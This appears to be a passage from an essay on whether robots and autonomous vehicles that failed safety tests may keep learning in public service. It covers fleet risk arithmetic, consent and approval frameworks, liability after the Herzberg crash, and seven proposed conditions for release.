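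Ten robots that learn separately make about 90 extra failures in total. If they share all their experience immediately, the total falls to nine. Sharing is less effective in practice. If the fleet gets a new policy only once every 100 missions, it makes about 14 extra failures. If updates are immediate but each robot learns only half as much from another robot's mission as from its own, the total is about 16.

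In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same time. But larger fleets also collected more experience in total, so this comparison doesn't show how many failures robots avoid by sharing experience.

### A dropped parcel or a death

If each failure is a dropped parcel worth $30, nine extra failures cost $270, which may be less than a day at a test site. A delivery company that pays for the damage could therefore reasonably let its robot learn on the job. Saving the cost of a test site could not justify the same curve if each failure kills someone, because it would mean nine extra deaths.

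Many real cases fall in between. If one failure in 1,000 is fatal, a single vehicle causes 0.009 extra deaths on average while it learns, and 1,000 vehicles learning separately would cause about nine. A company therefore has to consider the whole fleet when it decides whether the risk is small.

Medical research has a similar limit. All the guidelines that *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* examines allow researchers to waive consent only if the risk is no more than minimal, which generally means that any harm is both unlikely and minor. The risk of dropping a parcel on an empty doorstep would probably be minimal, but a risk of death would not. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* explains that the research must also be valuable enough to justify its risks. If a developer could learn the same thing at a test site, the value of that knowledge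 can't justify exposing the public.

Using a machine that failed its safety test can sometimes be justified even if it might kill someone, because people may also die if it isn't used. Suppose a robot fails its test because it falls over in 10% of its missions. People are trapped in a mine that rescuers can't enter, and only this robot can bring them medicine. Sending it is probably right, as long as a fall wouldn't injure anyone or block the tunnel. Letting it learn on the way is also reasonable if learning is more likely to improve its performance than to worsen it.

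*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) notes that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, similarly allows patients to receive an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one exists. A delivery company whose vans still work has an effective alternative, so it can't use this justification to field a system that failed its test.

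### Who should decide, and who answers for the harm

Medical researchers can ask each patient for consent before a trial, but a company can't ask every pedestrian who might meet its robot. Van de Poel gives two more reasons why individual consent doesn't suit new technology. Requiring it would give every affected person a veto, however large the public benefit, and the risks may be too poorly understood for anyone to give people the information they need.

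Van de Poel's framework instead requires the developer to inform the people affected and get approval from a democratically legitimate body. The people affected must also be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Since a majority could still impose a risk on a few, the framework also requires protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks and benefits.

These conditions are easier to meet in a warehouse than on a pavement. Warehouse staff can ask for other duties, but pedestrians can avoid the robot only by staying off the pavement, which is hardly a free choice. Some care-home residents may not be able to avoid the robot at all.

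The developer shouldn't authorise the release alone, because ending supervised practice early saves it money. An independent assessor should check the evidence first. A public authority should then decide whether to release the system in a public place. In a warehouse, the employer and the workers' representatives could decide, within the law.

The learning algorithm chooses its own trial actions, so whoever approves fielding the system can't review each experiment in advance. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that some of the common ways of limiting harm are hard to apply to systems that experiment on people in this way. The approval therefore has to set firm limits on what the system may try, where and for how long.

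Responsibility for harm can easily fall on the wrong person. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. According to Millar and Heppner, Uber faced no charges. A machine that learns in service may have no safety driver, and no engineer may have examined the version that caused the harm.

The company that switched on learning should be held responsible for that version. It chose the reward, the learning algorithm and the limits. It also decided that new versions could take control without review, so the lack of a review shouldn't be a defence. Others may share the blame, for example if a customer disables the override or deliberately reports failed missions as successes.

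Investigators also need to know which version was in control. Behdin and colleagues recommend treating saved versions of a model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which may suit a code-completion tool. But if a machine can injure people, the company should keep every version that has controlled it and the data used for each update.

### Conditions both sides could accept

Supporters of learning in service want experience that no test site can provide. Their opponents don't want the public to bear risks that a test site could have removed. A release could satisfy both if it met these conditions:

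1. The complete machine passes the test that the policy failed. An override, a lower speed or a narrower task prevents the known failure, and the team has tested this protection with the failed policy proposing the actions.
2. The robot has practised at a controlled site until further practice there stopped helping, and the developer can say which conditions exist only in service. This follows van de Poel's requirement that no other reasonable way of gaining the knowledge remains.
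3. Each update has to pass a gate before it takes control, and existing safeguards stay on.
4. An authority independent of the developer has approved the release for a limited place and time. People there know about the robot and can avoid it, and those who can't avoid it have extra protection.
5. The company reports failures and near misses. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues that automated vehicles will have to be tested on public streets at some risk to others, proposes making companies share such data. This could also spare other developers from repeating the same failures.
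6. A named company answers for every version and compensates anyone the machine harms.
7. The team sets a limit on failures before the release and stops learning if the robot reaches it.

For minor failures, the team can use the learning curve to set the limit. A robot that follows the curve should fail about 12 times in its first 300 missions, while one that keeps failing 10% of the time should fail about 30 times. If the team stops the robot at its 20th failure, one that is learning as expected has less than a 2% chance of being stopped in those 300 missions. One that isn't improving has about a 98% chance of being stopped, typically after around 200 missions. If a failure could seriously injure someone, the team should take the robot out of service the first time it happens.
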